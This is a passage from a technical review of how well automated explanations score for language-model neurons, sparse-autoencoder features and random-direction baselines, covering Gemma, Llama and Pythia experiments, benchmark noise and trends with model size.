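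The median detection score for Gemma's top-32 neurons is 0.59. An explanation with that score could still score 1 if it were tested only on passages that activate the neuron most strongly and passages that don't activate it. A low detection score can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor everywhere or that it is excellent for strong activations and useless for the rest.

The choice of examples for the explainer has similar effects. One SAE feature in layer 8 of Gemma is active on "buffer", but also on "buffet", "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it described things that separate or protect, and this explanation scored 0.80 in fuzzing. An explanation based on a random sample of active passages included the colloquial uses and scored 0.95.

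For a feature in layer 32, a wider sample made the explanation worse. The strongest examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while a random sample led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. On average, though, SAE features got slightly better fuzzing scores when the examples came from every decile (0.77) than when only the strongest were used (0.73). Paulo and colleagues made this comparison only for SAE features. The result might reverse for polysemantic neurons, because their weaker examples have less in common.

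Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the effect of weak activations more directly by comparing neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Their test, called a sort eval, measures how well a model can tell one unit's activating passages from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on passages from the top of their activation range, but clearly worse on passages from the whole range. The weaker activations of a single neuron formed several groups, each with its own theme.

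They also treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. A gated MLP layer multiplies two numbers to get each activation, and one of them decides the sign. At high values, the positive and negative activations respond to two roughly perpendicular input directions. Paulo and colleagues don't mention separating them. If they ranked activations by absolute value, the active passages for one neuron would mix two patterns, which would lower its score. If they ranked by signed value, negative activations would count as inactive.

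Keeping only the top activations of a finished model is also very different from training a model to use only a few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model trained with eight active neurons at a time had a mean detection-style score of 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for one with the same loss. The test used 100 neurons per model and sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength. Like the tests of CRATE and self-ablating transformers, it included no random directions. But the ordinary models scored about the same as Gemma's neurons, and the large increase came from changing what the network learned.

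### Intervention scores

Paulo and colleagues used random directions as a control in one more experiment, which measured what a unit does to the model's output. They let Gemma write up to eight tokens after a prompt, then repeated this while adding the unit's direction to the activations. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each continuation and estimated the probability of the explanation. The explanations were short phrases for what the intervention promotes, such as "numbers". The score is

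S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the explanation, i is the text with the intervention, and g is the text without it. If reading the altered text raises the probability of the phrase from 1 to 5 per cent, that pair contributes log 5 ≈ 1.6.

A strong enough push along any direction could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to explain. The researchers therefore adjusted the interventions so that all of them changed the next-token probabilities by the same average amount in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They wrote the explanations from 10 prompts and scored them on 30 others.

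In layer 32, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and the difference grew with the strength of the intervention. The features also scored higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. SAE features scored higher in later layers, but random directions remained unexplainable even there.

Random directions therefore got a little credit in fuzzing and detection but almost none for their effects. This may be because a random direction is active on tokens that happen to have similar vectors, while adding it to the model changes many unrelated outputs at once. The two kinds of score have different units, so the comparison is only qualitative.

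Paulo and colleagues did not report intervention scores for neurons. Those scores might have made some neurons look more interpretable. One SAE feature in layer 32 makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Some neurons with detection scores near 0.6 could also have a clear effect on the output even though it is hard to describe what activates them.

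### Transluce's neuron descriptions

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024), published at about the same time, gives a much more favourable impression of Llama's neurons. It describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. Generating the descriptions cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

In a test on 100 randomly chosen neurons, their automated descriptions had a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The human expert's 0.55 is a simulation score, for which chance is about 0, so it isn't comparable to the fuzzing score of 0.55 that Paulo and colleagues report for Llama's neurons. If a scorer answers "yes" half the time on equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages, the correlation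 between its answers and the truth is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a fuzzing score of 0.55 corresponds roughly to a correlation of only 0.10.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of passages. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 passages with the highest activations and five random ones, so four fifths of the test came from the top of the neuron's range. They acknowledge that the scores do not represent the neuron's full behaviour. They also described positive and negative activations separately, which is fairer to gated neurons. One neuron, for example, activates negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest and positively on phrases such as "east coast".

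Part of a score on such passages can come from recognising which ones strongly activate the neuron. In Chen's analysis of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a rule that predicted constant activity on each neuron's five top passages and none on the others scored 0.227. Bills and colleagues' simulator, using GPT-4's explanations, scored 0.160 on the same passages.

Selection also helped. Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of passages, whereas the human wrote about three per neuron and could revise them to improve the score. In an example with only five candidates, for a neuron in the last layer, four descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while "word fragments" containing "ab" or similar letters scored 0.86. The average of the five was 0.25. Across neurons, the chosen descriptions lost only 0.04 on average when tested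 on fresh passages, so the gain from selection isn't just overfitting. But random directions would probably benefit from choosing the best of 25 descriptions too.

The simulator made an even larger difference. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations from neuron descriptions. The mean scores fell to 0.38 for automated descriptions and 0.34 for human ones when an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replaced it as the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people.

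The scores also vary a lot around the mean. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, they form two separate peaks, so some neurons are much easier to describe than others. Llama's neurons could likewise include a sizeable minority with clear meanings, even though Paulo and colleagues found a median score near the random baseline. Their upper quartile of 0.62 is consistent with this.

Choi and colleagues scored no random directions, so their results don't give a neuron gap for Llama, however good the descriptions are. Adding random directions to their pipeline would also require a different simulator, because theirs was fine-tuned on thousands of examples of how neurons behave and none of how random directions behave. That training would give neurons an advantage even if both were equally easy to describe.

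## Gemma 2 2B: random directions inside a sparse autoencoder

The untrained SAE that scored 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B was entirely random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues froze only part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest. They worked on the residual stream, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. According to the abstract, these partly random SAEs match fully trained ones in interpretability, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. However, the SAE with the high score had a trained encoder, so its result doesn't show that random directions are nearly as easy to explain as learned ones. The SAE whose units were random directions scored much lower.

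### Three frozen baselines

These SAEs have two separate matrices, whereas the Pythia-70M autoencoders used a single matrix for both jobs. The encoder determines when each unit is active, and the decoder determines what an active unit adds to the reconstruction:

c = σ(W_enc x + b),  x̂ = W_dec c + b′

The function σ sets small values to zero. In a BatchTopK SAE, it keeps only the largest activations in a batch of tokens, an average of 160 per token in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues scored. In a JumpReLU SAE, each unit has its own threshold, learned in training.

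The frozen-decoder SAE has random decoder directions that never change. In the soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains as usual in both. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random while the decoder trains.

Only the frozen encoder turns a unit's activity into a thresholded random projection. If w is the unit's random direction and θ is the cutoff, the unit's activity is

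c = w · x + b if that is above θ, and 0 otherwise

This is a random direction, as in the earlier experiments, but with a threshold added. Of the 73,728 units, 160 are active at a time, so a typical unit is active on about one token in 460.

### What the scores compare

For each kind of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 units at random, leaving out "dead" ones that were active on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each unit from up to 15 of the sequences that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the explanation to judge which of 100 test sequences activated the unit. Fifty of them did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random sequences that didn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The explanation scores appear to come from a single run, although the researchers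 repeated most of their other measurements with three random seeds.

The fully trained BatchTopK SAE had a mean score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen version had 0.88 (the abstract's figure is 0.87). For the frozen encoder, the text gives no mean, only that about 30 per cent of units scored above 0.7. If the other 70 per cent scored 0.7 or less, the mean cannot be higher than

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

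and it would only be that high if every unit in the top group had a perfect score and every other unit scored exactly 0.7. The true mean is probably well below that. The 30 per cent is itself uncertain, because a sample of 200 units gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 24 to 36 per cent.

The abstract also reports near matches on two other tests, each from a different baseline. Sparse probing measures how well a single unit can classify text by a given concept. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on this test, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. Causal editing measures whether changing a few units can alter one fact in the model's output and leave others alone. Here the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and none of the abstract's three headline figures comes from the frozen encoder.

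### Why a trained encoder is enough

A unit's explanation score depends on which text activates it, and the decoder does not affect this after training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this by shuffling the decoder directions among the units of a trained SAE at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The mean explanation score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle, while the score for causal editing, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A random decoder can therefore lower explanation scores only by changing what the encoder learns during training.

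The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that an ordinary SAE had nearly finished improving while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. They calculate a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 random directions would start within that distance of a given feature. They therefore argue that the SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions after very small adjustments.

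But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Let s be the random starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it. The direction

0.8 s + 0.6 f

has length one and is just within the limit, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder direction cannot coincide with the feature, but it can point towards it about 30 times more strongly than a random direction would.

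Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs) from 0.785 to 0.691, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. They take this as evidence that the test does not require learned directions. Even at 0.95, however, a decoder direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, and nothing restricts the encoder.

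### A fully random SAE in the same layer

Chanin also tested a random encoder by replacing the SAE's weights with random ones and giving all 16,384 units the same threshold. He set the threshold so that about 124.5 units were active on an average token, compared with 124.7 in the trained SAE. Over three runs with 200 units each, the random units had a mean explanation score of 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained ones. The difference of 0.096 is about eight times the variation between runs, so the trained units were almost certainly easier to explain.

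It is harder to tell how far 0.694 is above chance, because that depends on the mix of test passages. If ten of every 14 passages were inactive, a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71. Comparing the two SAEs is safest, because both went through the same test. The frozen-encoder result supports the same conclusion, and its scores are easier to interpret because its test was balanced.

### How a random projection can score 0.7

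Roughly 30 per cent of random directions still have scores that would be respectable for a learned feature. The threshold is part of the reason. As with the random directions in Gemma 2 9B, tokens with similar vectors tend to activate the same unit. By a similar rough estimate, a unit that is active on one token has nearly a 50 per cent chance of being active on another whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the first. The top 15 sequences may therefore contain many very similar tokens, which GPT-4o-mini can describe.

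Cunningham and colleagues found no such benefit when they added a threshold to random directions in Pythia-70M, but their threshold was probably much lower. Their simulator also had to predict the activity on each token, whereas the judge here only has to predict whether a sequence activates the unit at all.

The balanced test set does the rest. Suppose a random unit responds to several unrelated kinds of text, and its explanation covers just one of them. If the judge recognises 45 per cent of the active sequences and correctly rejects 95 per cent of the inactive ones, the score is

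(0.45 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.70

although the explanation misses more than half of the unit's activity. On ordinary text, the same explanation would look much worse. If the unit were active in 2 per cent of 10,000 passages, the judge would find 90 of the 200 active ones and wrongly pick out 490 others. Only about 16 per cent of the passages it picked would actually activate the unit.

None of this explains why Paulo and colleagues got scores so close to chance from random directions in Gemma 2 9B. Their test was also balanced, and its cutoff was even stricter. The low scores may be partly because their test was harder for every kind of unit. Their largest Gemma SAE had a median detection score of 0.74, well below the 0.90 in Gemma 2 2B.

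The type of cutoff may matter too. Paulo and colleagues kept exactly 50 random directions active on every token. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active units per token across a batch, so tokens with unusually long vectors can activate far more units than others. If those tokens have something in common, such as a role in formatting, many random units will share an explanation that is easy to write. Scoring the frozen encoder's units with one another's explanations would test this, since shared patterns would keep the shuffled scores well above 0.5.

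Korznikov and colleagues also found explanations such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" among the best-scoring units sampled from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs. These show that a frozen SAE can contain describable units, but they are a poor guide to the typical unit because they are the best of 200.

### Isotropic and covariance-matched starts

Korznikov and colleagues tried both isotropic and covariance-matched directions as the random values. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

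| SAE | Start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Isotropic | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Isotropic | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen encoder | Covariance-matched | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

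Matching the covariance helped the frozen decoder reconstruct the activations, because more of its directions pointed where the activations varied. The gain was similar at layer 19 and at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Matching the covariance made little difference to probing or editing.

The frozen encoder performed worse. Explained variance dropped sharply only at layer 12, but sparse probing performance also fell in five of the six comparisons across layers, models and SAE types. A likely reason is that covariance-matched directions cluster around the same few dominant patterns, so the units are more alike and the SAE can distinguish fewer things.

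In their main experiments, Korznikov and colleagues used the better start for each baseline, which for the frozen encoder was isotropic directions. The 30 per cent above 0.7 is therefore a result for uniformly drawn random directions. They did not publish explanation scores for both kinds of start, and nobody has yet shown whether covariance-matched directions are easier to explain. The fall in sparse probing doesn't settle this, because probing picks the best unit from tens of thousands, so its score falls when units are alike, whereas a mean explanation score could rise if all the units followed the same easily described pattern.

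### A criticism of the metrics

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ended with the claim that SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Korznikov and colleagues concluded instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In a revised version from November 2026, they call the findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They ask researchers who propose a new SAE to train all three baselines alongside it and report the differences metric by metric.

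The narrower claim fits the evidence better. In 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, the trained SAE was significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. It also clearly beat the random encoder on explanation scores. The soft-frozen result does show that a high explanation score does not indicate whether the decoder directions are right. This matters because researchers use those directions to change a model's behaviour.

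Some later tests do separate trained SAEs from frozen ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random seeds. Li removed one feature from the model's activations, then separately removed the best-matching feature of another SAE, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. The changes were nearly the same for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, but for none when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. A frozen random decoder has almost no chance of passing this test, because removing a random direction takes away different information than removing the original feature.

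A soft-frozen decoder would probably also fail. If two of its directions started from unrelated random directions, each could reach a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature, but their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) also worked with image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They found that several existing metrics failed to distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, but that matching units to human-labelled concepts did distinguish them. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score, because a larger SAE has more units that could match a label by chance.

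### How much noise there is in an explanation score

The closest thing to a published reply is Chanin's May 2026 study of how reliable the usual SAE benchmarks are, which cites the frozen baselines as complementary work. He scored the same trained SAE five times with different random seeds, using 1,000 units each time. The mean explanation score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. From this he calculates that if two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

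With only 200 units, the noise should be about √5 times larger, which raises that minimum to roughly 0.035. The difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs is smaller than this, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether it is due to chance or the trained SAE is really a little better. The difference of 0.096 between trained and random units is well above the noise.

Explanation scores were not very good at ranking SAEs either. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each at many checkpoints. The scores rose during training, which suggests that they respond to something the SAE learns. But the spread between the four SAEs was only 1.8 times the variation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error. Chanin describes choosing the best SAE from a single checkpoint with that much noise as roughly a coin flip. He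 had checked sparse probing against known features in synthetic data, but he could not do the same for explanation scores because that data contained no text to explain.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection, the kind of score used here, was the most stable of the four they tested. Its mean in Pythia-160M still ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections, a spread about as large as the difference between trained and soft-frozen SAEs. Fuzzing was much less stable. Rewording an explanation changed which features got high fuzzing scores but mostly didn't affect detection scores. That is a reason to put more weight on the detection scores in Gemma 2 9B, where the difference between neurons and random directions was 0.05 instead of 0.07.

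### From the residual stream to MLP neurons

Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Chanin scored any neurons, so their results don't measure the gap between neurons and random directions. A trained SAE's higher score than a random encoder shows that the residual stream has directions that are easier to describe than random ones. The neurons of an MLP layer may or may not be easier to describe than random directions in their own space, and random directions could also score differently there. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and they do not claim that the differences would be the same size for them.

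The scoring procedure has the same weakness on Gemma 2 2B. If 30 per cent of the model's neurons scored above 0.7 on the same balanced test, that alone would not be evidence that neurons are natural units, because random directions in the residual stream did equally well.

Measuring the neuron gap would require random directions from the MLP layer itself, thresholded to be active as rarely as the neurons and scored on the same test. If the noise were similar to that in Chanin's runs, 200 units per group would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.035, and 1,000 to detect a gap of 0.016.

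## Model size: falling neuron scores and moving baselines

In the original 2023 study, Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores fall as the subject model grows. Atkinson and Feucht describe the fall as steep, whereas larger explainers raised scores only slowly. Scores were already low in GPT-2 XL, where about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

Bills and colleagues suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Larger models have more of these layers, and that alone could lower their mean score. Suppose that the first layer's neurons average 0.25 in every model, and that the average drops by 0.004 with each further layer. A 12-layer model then has a mean of 0.23 and a 48-layer model a mean of 0.16, although layer 10 scores the same in both. Comparing only layers with the same number would remove this effect, but layer 10 is near the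 end of the 12-layer model and in the first quarter of the 48-layer model.

For the same reason, the similar means for layer 10 of GPT-2 small (0.147) and for GPT-2 XL (about 0.15) don't show that scores held steady. The GPT-2 small figure covers a single late layer, while the GPT-2 XL figure covers all 48 layers.

### Possible causes of the fall

The neurons of larger models may really be less interpretable. This would happen if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons, so that each neuron had to take part in more of them. As an example of how much mixing is possible, *Sparse Transformer* trained an ordinary MLP layer to reproduce the output of a much wider sparse one, and found that each ordinary neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons.

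Scores may also fall because each neuron still represents one thing, but one that is harder to describe in a short phrase. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or updating a count of sentences. An explanation of what activates the neuron misses this role, and larger models may have more neurons whose role is clearer from their effects than from their inputs.

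The explainer may also be too weak. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of human annotators. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers wrote better explanations of SAE features, but that the benefit levelled off, with little difference between Claude and Llama 70B. Scores also depend on the model that does the scoring. Larger scoring models produced higher scores from the same explanations, and Transluce's scores for Llama's neurons dropped sharply when a different simulator used the same descriptions.

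Finally, a fixed test can become harder to pass as models grow. Bills and colleagues used 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If a neuron responds to something that occurs once in a million tokens, the collection contains about three instances, and at least 17 of the top 20 fragments will show something else. The explainer would describe the wrong thing, even though the neuron had a single clear meaning. A neuron that depends on text 200 tokens earlier would never show its normal behaviour in such short fragments.

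Random directions scored at each size would help to separate these causes:

| What changes as the model grows | Neuron score | Random-direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Features lie further from the neuron axes | Falls | Changes little |
| Features become harder to describe | Falls | Falls |
| The explainer or simulator falls behind | Falls | Falls |
| The sample of text misses more of what matters | Falls | Probably falls |
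| The layer gets wider, and nothing else changes | Unchanged | Falls |

A falling neuron score alone is consistent with any of the first four rows, and only the first row is specifically about the neuron axes. If scores for random directions fell just as much, the larger layer would be harder to describe along any axis, and neurons would keep their full advantage over random directions.

### How width lowers the random baseline

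The last row comes from the formula for the largest weight in a random direction, √(2 ln(2n) / n), which is roughly what a perfect explanation of the direction's best-represented neuron would score. The formula gives 0.075 for the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small, 0.054 for the 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 0.038 for the 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B. If neurons averaged 0.15 in both the narrowest and the widest of these layers, and random directions scored what the formula predicts, the neuron gap would grow by about half, from 0.075 to 0.112, only because the random directions scored lower.

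The wider gap would mean that each neuron stands out more from an arbitrary mixture of its layer, but not that training had moved features closer to the neuron axes in the larger model. One way to remove the effect is to spread every random direction over the same number of neurons at each model size, for example 3,072 chosen at random from the larger layer's 14,336. The formula then gives 0.075 for both layers.

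Correlations between neurons should make the effect smaller. In the experiments by Jha and Reagen, the effective number of directions that share a layer's variance grew roughly as the square root of its width. If that number were 100 at a width of 3,072, it would be about 216 at 14,336, and the best match for a random direction would fall by a quarter, from about 0.27 to 0.20, instead of by half. The two estimates differ enough that the baseline has to be measured at each size rather than calculated from width alone.

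Width causes a different problem for detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token. With that setting, the average neuron would be active on 1 per cent of tokens in a layer of 3,072 neurons, but on only about 0.2 per cent in a layer of 14,336. This difference in frequency could raise or lower the wider model's scores.

The baseline also needs enough units. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared only 25 BERT coordinates with 33 random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that they gave no confidence intervals. At that sample size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points either way. A study with so few units at each model size could easily miss a gap that opened or closed.

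### Difference or ratio

Even with good measurements, the trend can depend on how one compares the two scores. These numbers are invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Random directions | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.7 |

By the difference, neurons have lost half their advantage. By the ratio, their advantage has grown.

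Whether the difference or the ratio is the better guide depends on what changed the scores. A weaker explainer or simulator might multiply every score by about the same factor. If it halved them all, the smaller model's scores would fall from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.05. The ratio would correctly stay at 2.0, but the difference would shrink even though neurons were as special as before. If instead the layer had one easily described pattern that added 0.05 to every unit's score, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.15. The difference would correctly stay at 0.10, but the ratio would drop to 1.7.

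Two of the causes above are enough to produce the whole table without any change in how features line up with neurons. If the explainer does worse on the larger model, and every score falls to 40 per cent of its earlier value, neurons score 0.08 and random directions 0.04. If the larger model's layers are also wider, and this lowers the random score by another quarter, that score falls to 0.03.

The ratio is also much noisier than the difference, because it divides by a small number. With 1,000 units in each group and a standard deviation of 0.2 between units, the ratio of 2.7 has a standard error of about 0.6, so the rise from 2.0 could easily be chance. The fall in the difference, from 0.10 to 0.05, is about four times its standard error. If random directions averaged zero or less, the ratio would have no useful meaning.

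For detection and fuzzing, the ratio makes sense only after subtracting the chance score of 0.5. In fuzzing, Gemma's neurons score 0.62 and the random directions score 0.55, a ratio of 1.1. Subtracting chance from each raises the ratio to 2.4. Publishing all four means with their uncertainties is safest, since readers can then compute either comparison.

### Recent evidence on neurons and size

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored both neurons and random directions at several model sizes. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) scored both, but only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its main purpose was to predict clinical trial outcomes from SAE features with verified names, and it tested other kinds of unit for comparison, including neurons and random directions. One language model named each unit, and another, given only the name, had to pick out the held-out passages on which the unit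 was active. 25 per cent of neurons and 20 per cent of random directions passed. On a harder version of the test, 7 per cent of neurons and 4 per cent of random directions passed.

These figures are ambiguous in the same way as the invented example, because the difference is larger on the easier test and the ratio is larger on the harder one. Shen's "neurons" are also coordinates of the layer 19 activations with negative values set to zero, not MLP neurons, so the comparison is more like the one between residual axes and random directions in Pythia-70M.

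*Sparse Transformer* reports neuron scores from a detection-style test for ordinary models with several MLP widths, and the scores rise with width instead of falling. These models all have five layers and a residual stream of 256 coordinates.

| Neurons per MLP layer | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

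The rise from the narrowest to the widest layer is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. It fits the idea that neurons can specialise more when there are more of them for the same amount of material. It does not contradict the trend that Bills and colleagues found, because their larger models were also deeper and were trained on far more varied text than children's stories. But it suggests that width alone does not make neurons hard to explain. The experiment had no random baseline. Random directions might well have scored lower in the wider layers, in which case the gap between neurons and random directions grew by more than the neuron scores did.

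Some neurons may also improve with size while the average gets worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Dravid and colleagues (2026) found recurring populations of neurons that become more selective as the model grows, responding to fewer unrelated things. A mean over all neurons could hide this if those populations were a small part of the network.

### Trained and random Pythia models

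The one control that researchers have run over a wide range of sizes randomises the network instead of the direction. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- In the "step-0" version, the weights are those the model had before any training.
- In a re-randomised version, they replaced every weight with a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it belonged to.
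- Another re-randomised version keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the start and end of the network, and randomises everything else.
- A control version keeps all the trained weights but feeds the model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector. The word "small" then enters the network as a different vector every time it occurs.

They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. They measured the AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

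Features from the random networks scored much closer to features from the trained networks than to the noise control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider at 70 million parameters and narrower at 6.9 billion, where the trained model's features also scored worse in the later layers. Scores fell with depth in the three smallest models but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two models where they tried it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with only twice as many features as the stream has coordinates and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their explanation scores were about the same.

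Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control, whereas Bills and colleagues found that neuron scores fell. Scores rose even in networks that had learned nothing, so the rise in trained models does not show that larger networks learn more interpretable features. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the SAE caused the rise. They gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the stream has coordinates, so the smallest model's SAE had about 33,000 features and the largest model's had 262,000. With more features, each one covers less, and its activity is easier to predict.

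The Pythia results show that a high explanation score does not require a trained network, and that the score to beat can rise with model size. They don't provide an estimate of how random directions score at different sizes, because an SAE trained on a random network still learns its directions from the activations and can find whatever structure those activations have. The frozen SAEs in Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, had random directions in a trained network.

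The reason seems to be that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, but they now lie along the columns of WD, and an SAE can be trained to find those directions instead. In a language model, token identity is one such feature. The noise control did so badly because it destroys token identity.

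A random nonlinear layer may add sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs could represent these data with far fewer active units than they needed for normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance. After both had passed through an untrained two-layer network, the noise had become nearly as easy to represent sparsely as the structured data.

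### Single tokens and abstract features

Critics objected that most features of random networks respond to a single token, which makes them the easiest kind to explain. If a feature is active only on "tasks", the explanation "the word tasks" predicts its activations almost perfectly. Anthropic had already found such features in 2023, when it trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features responded to one token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

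The examples that Heap and colleagues published from the 6.9-billion model support the objection. Each of the nine features from its randomised versions is active on a single token in the passages shown. One is active on the token "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" or "Tony Stark". The explainer wrongly described it as active on nouns for people or things with authority over something, so even a very simple feature can get a wrong explanation. In the trained model, a layer 8 feature is active on both "Development" and "Authority" in text about economic growth, but a layer 0 feature is active only on "Security", so trained networks have single-token features too.

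To measure the difference, they computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

For the "Stark" feature, one share is 1 and the rest are 0, so H = 0. A feature that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has H = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later features depend less on the exact word. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

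High entropy doesn't make a feature abstract, since the noise control's features had the highest entropy and almost no describable meaning. Entropy is more informative when combined with the explanation score. In random networks, features spread over many tokens tended to get low scores. Only the trained network also had features of this kind that were well explained. An average score hides them because it counts a good explanation of one word as much as a good explanation of an idea.

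Heap and colleagues narrowed their claims as they revised their paper. In the first version, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, they concluded that SAEs may provide limited insight into what a network has learned to compute, and that the results held across model sizes and layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* still cites the paper under that title. In the revised version, whose title is about automated interpretability metrics, Heap and colleagues write that the scores can be surprisingly similar under certain conditions, and that this does not mean SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained networks. They ask for measures of how abstract a feature is and what it contributes to the network's computation, with random networks as a standard comparison.

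The narrower claim is better supported. The entropy results show that the features of trained and random networks differ, so the score is at least partly at fault. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found another difference in GPT-2. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model could also reach high detection scores, but their features did not recur when the researchers retrained the SAE with a different random seed.

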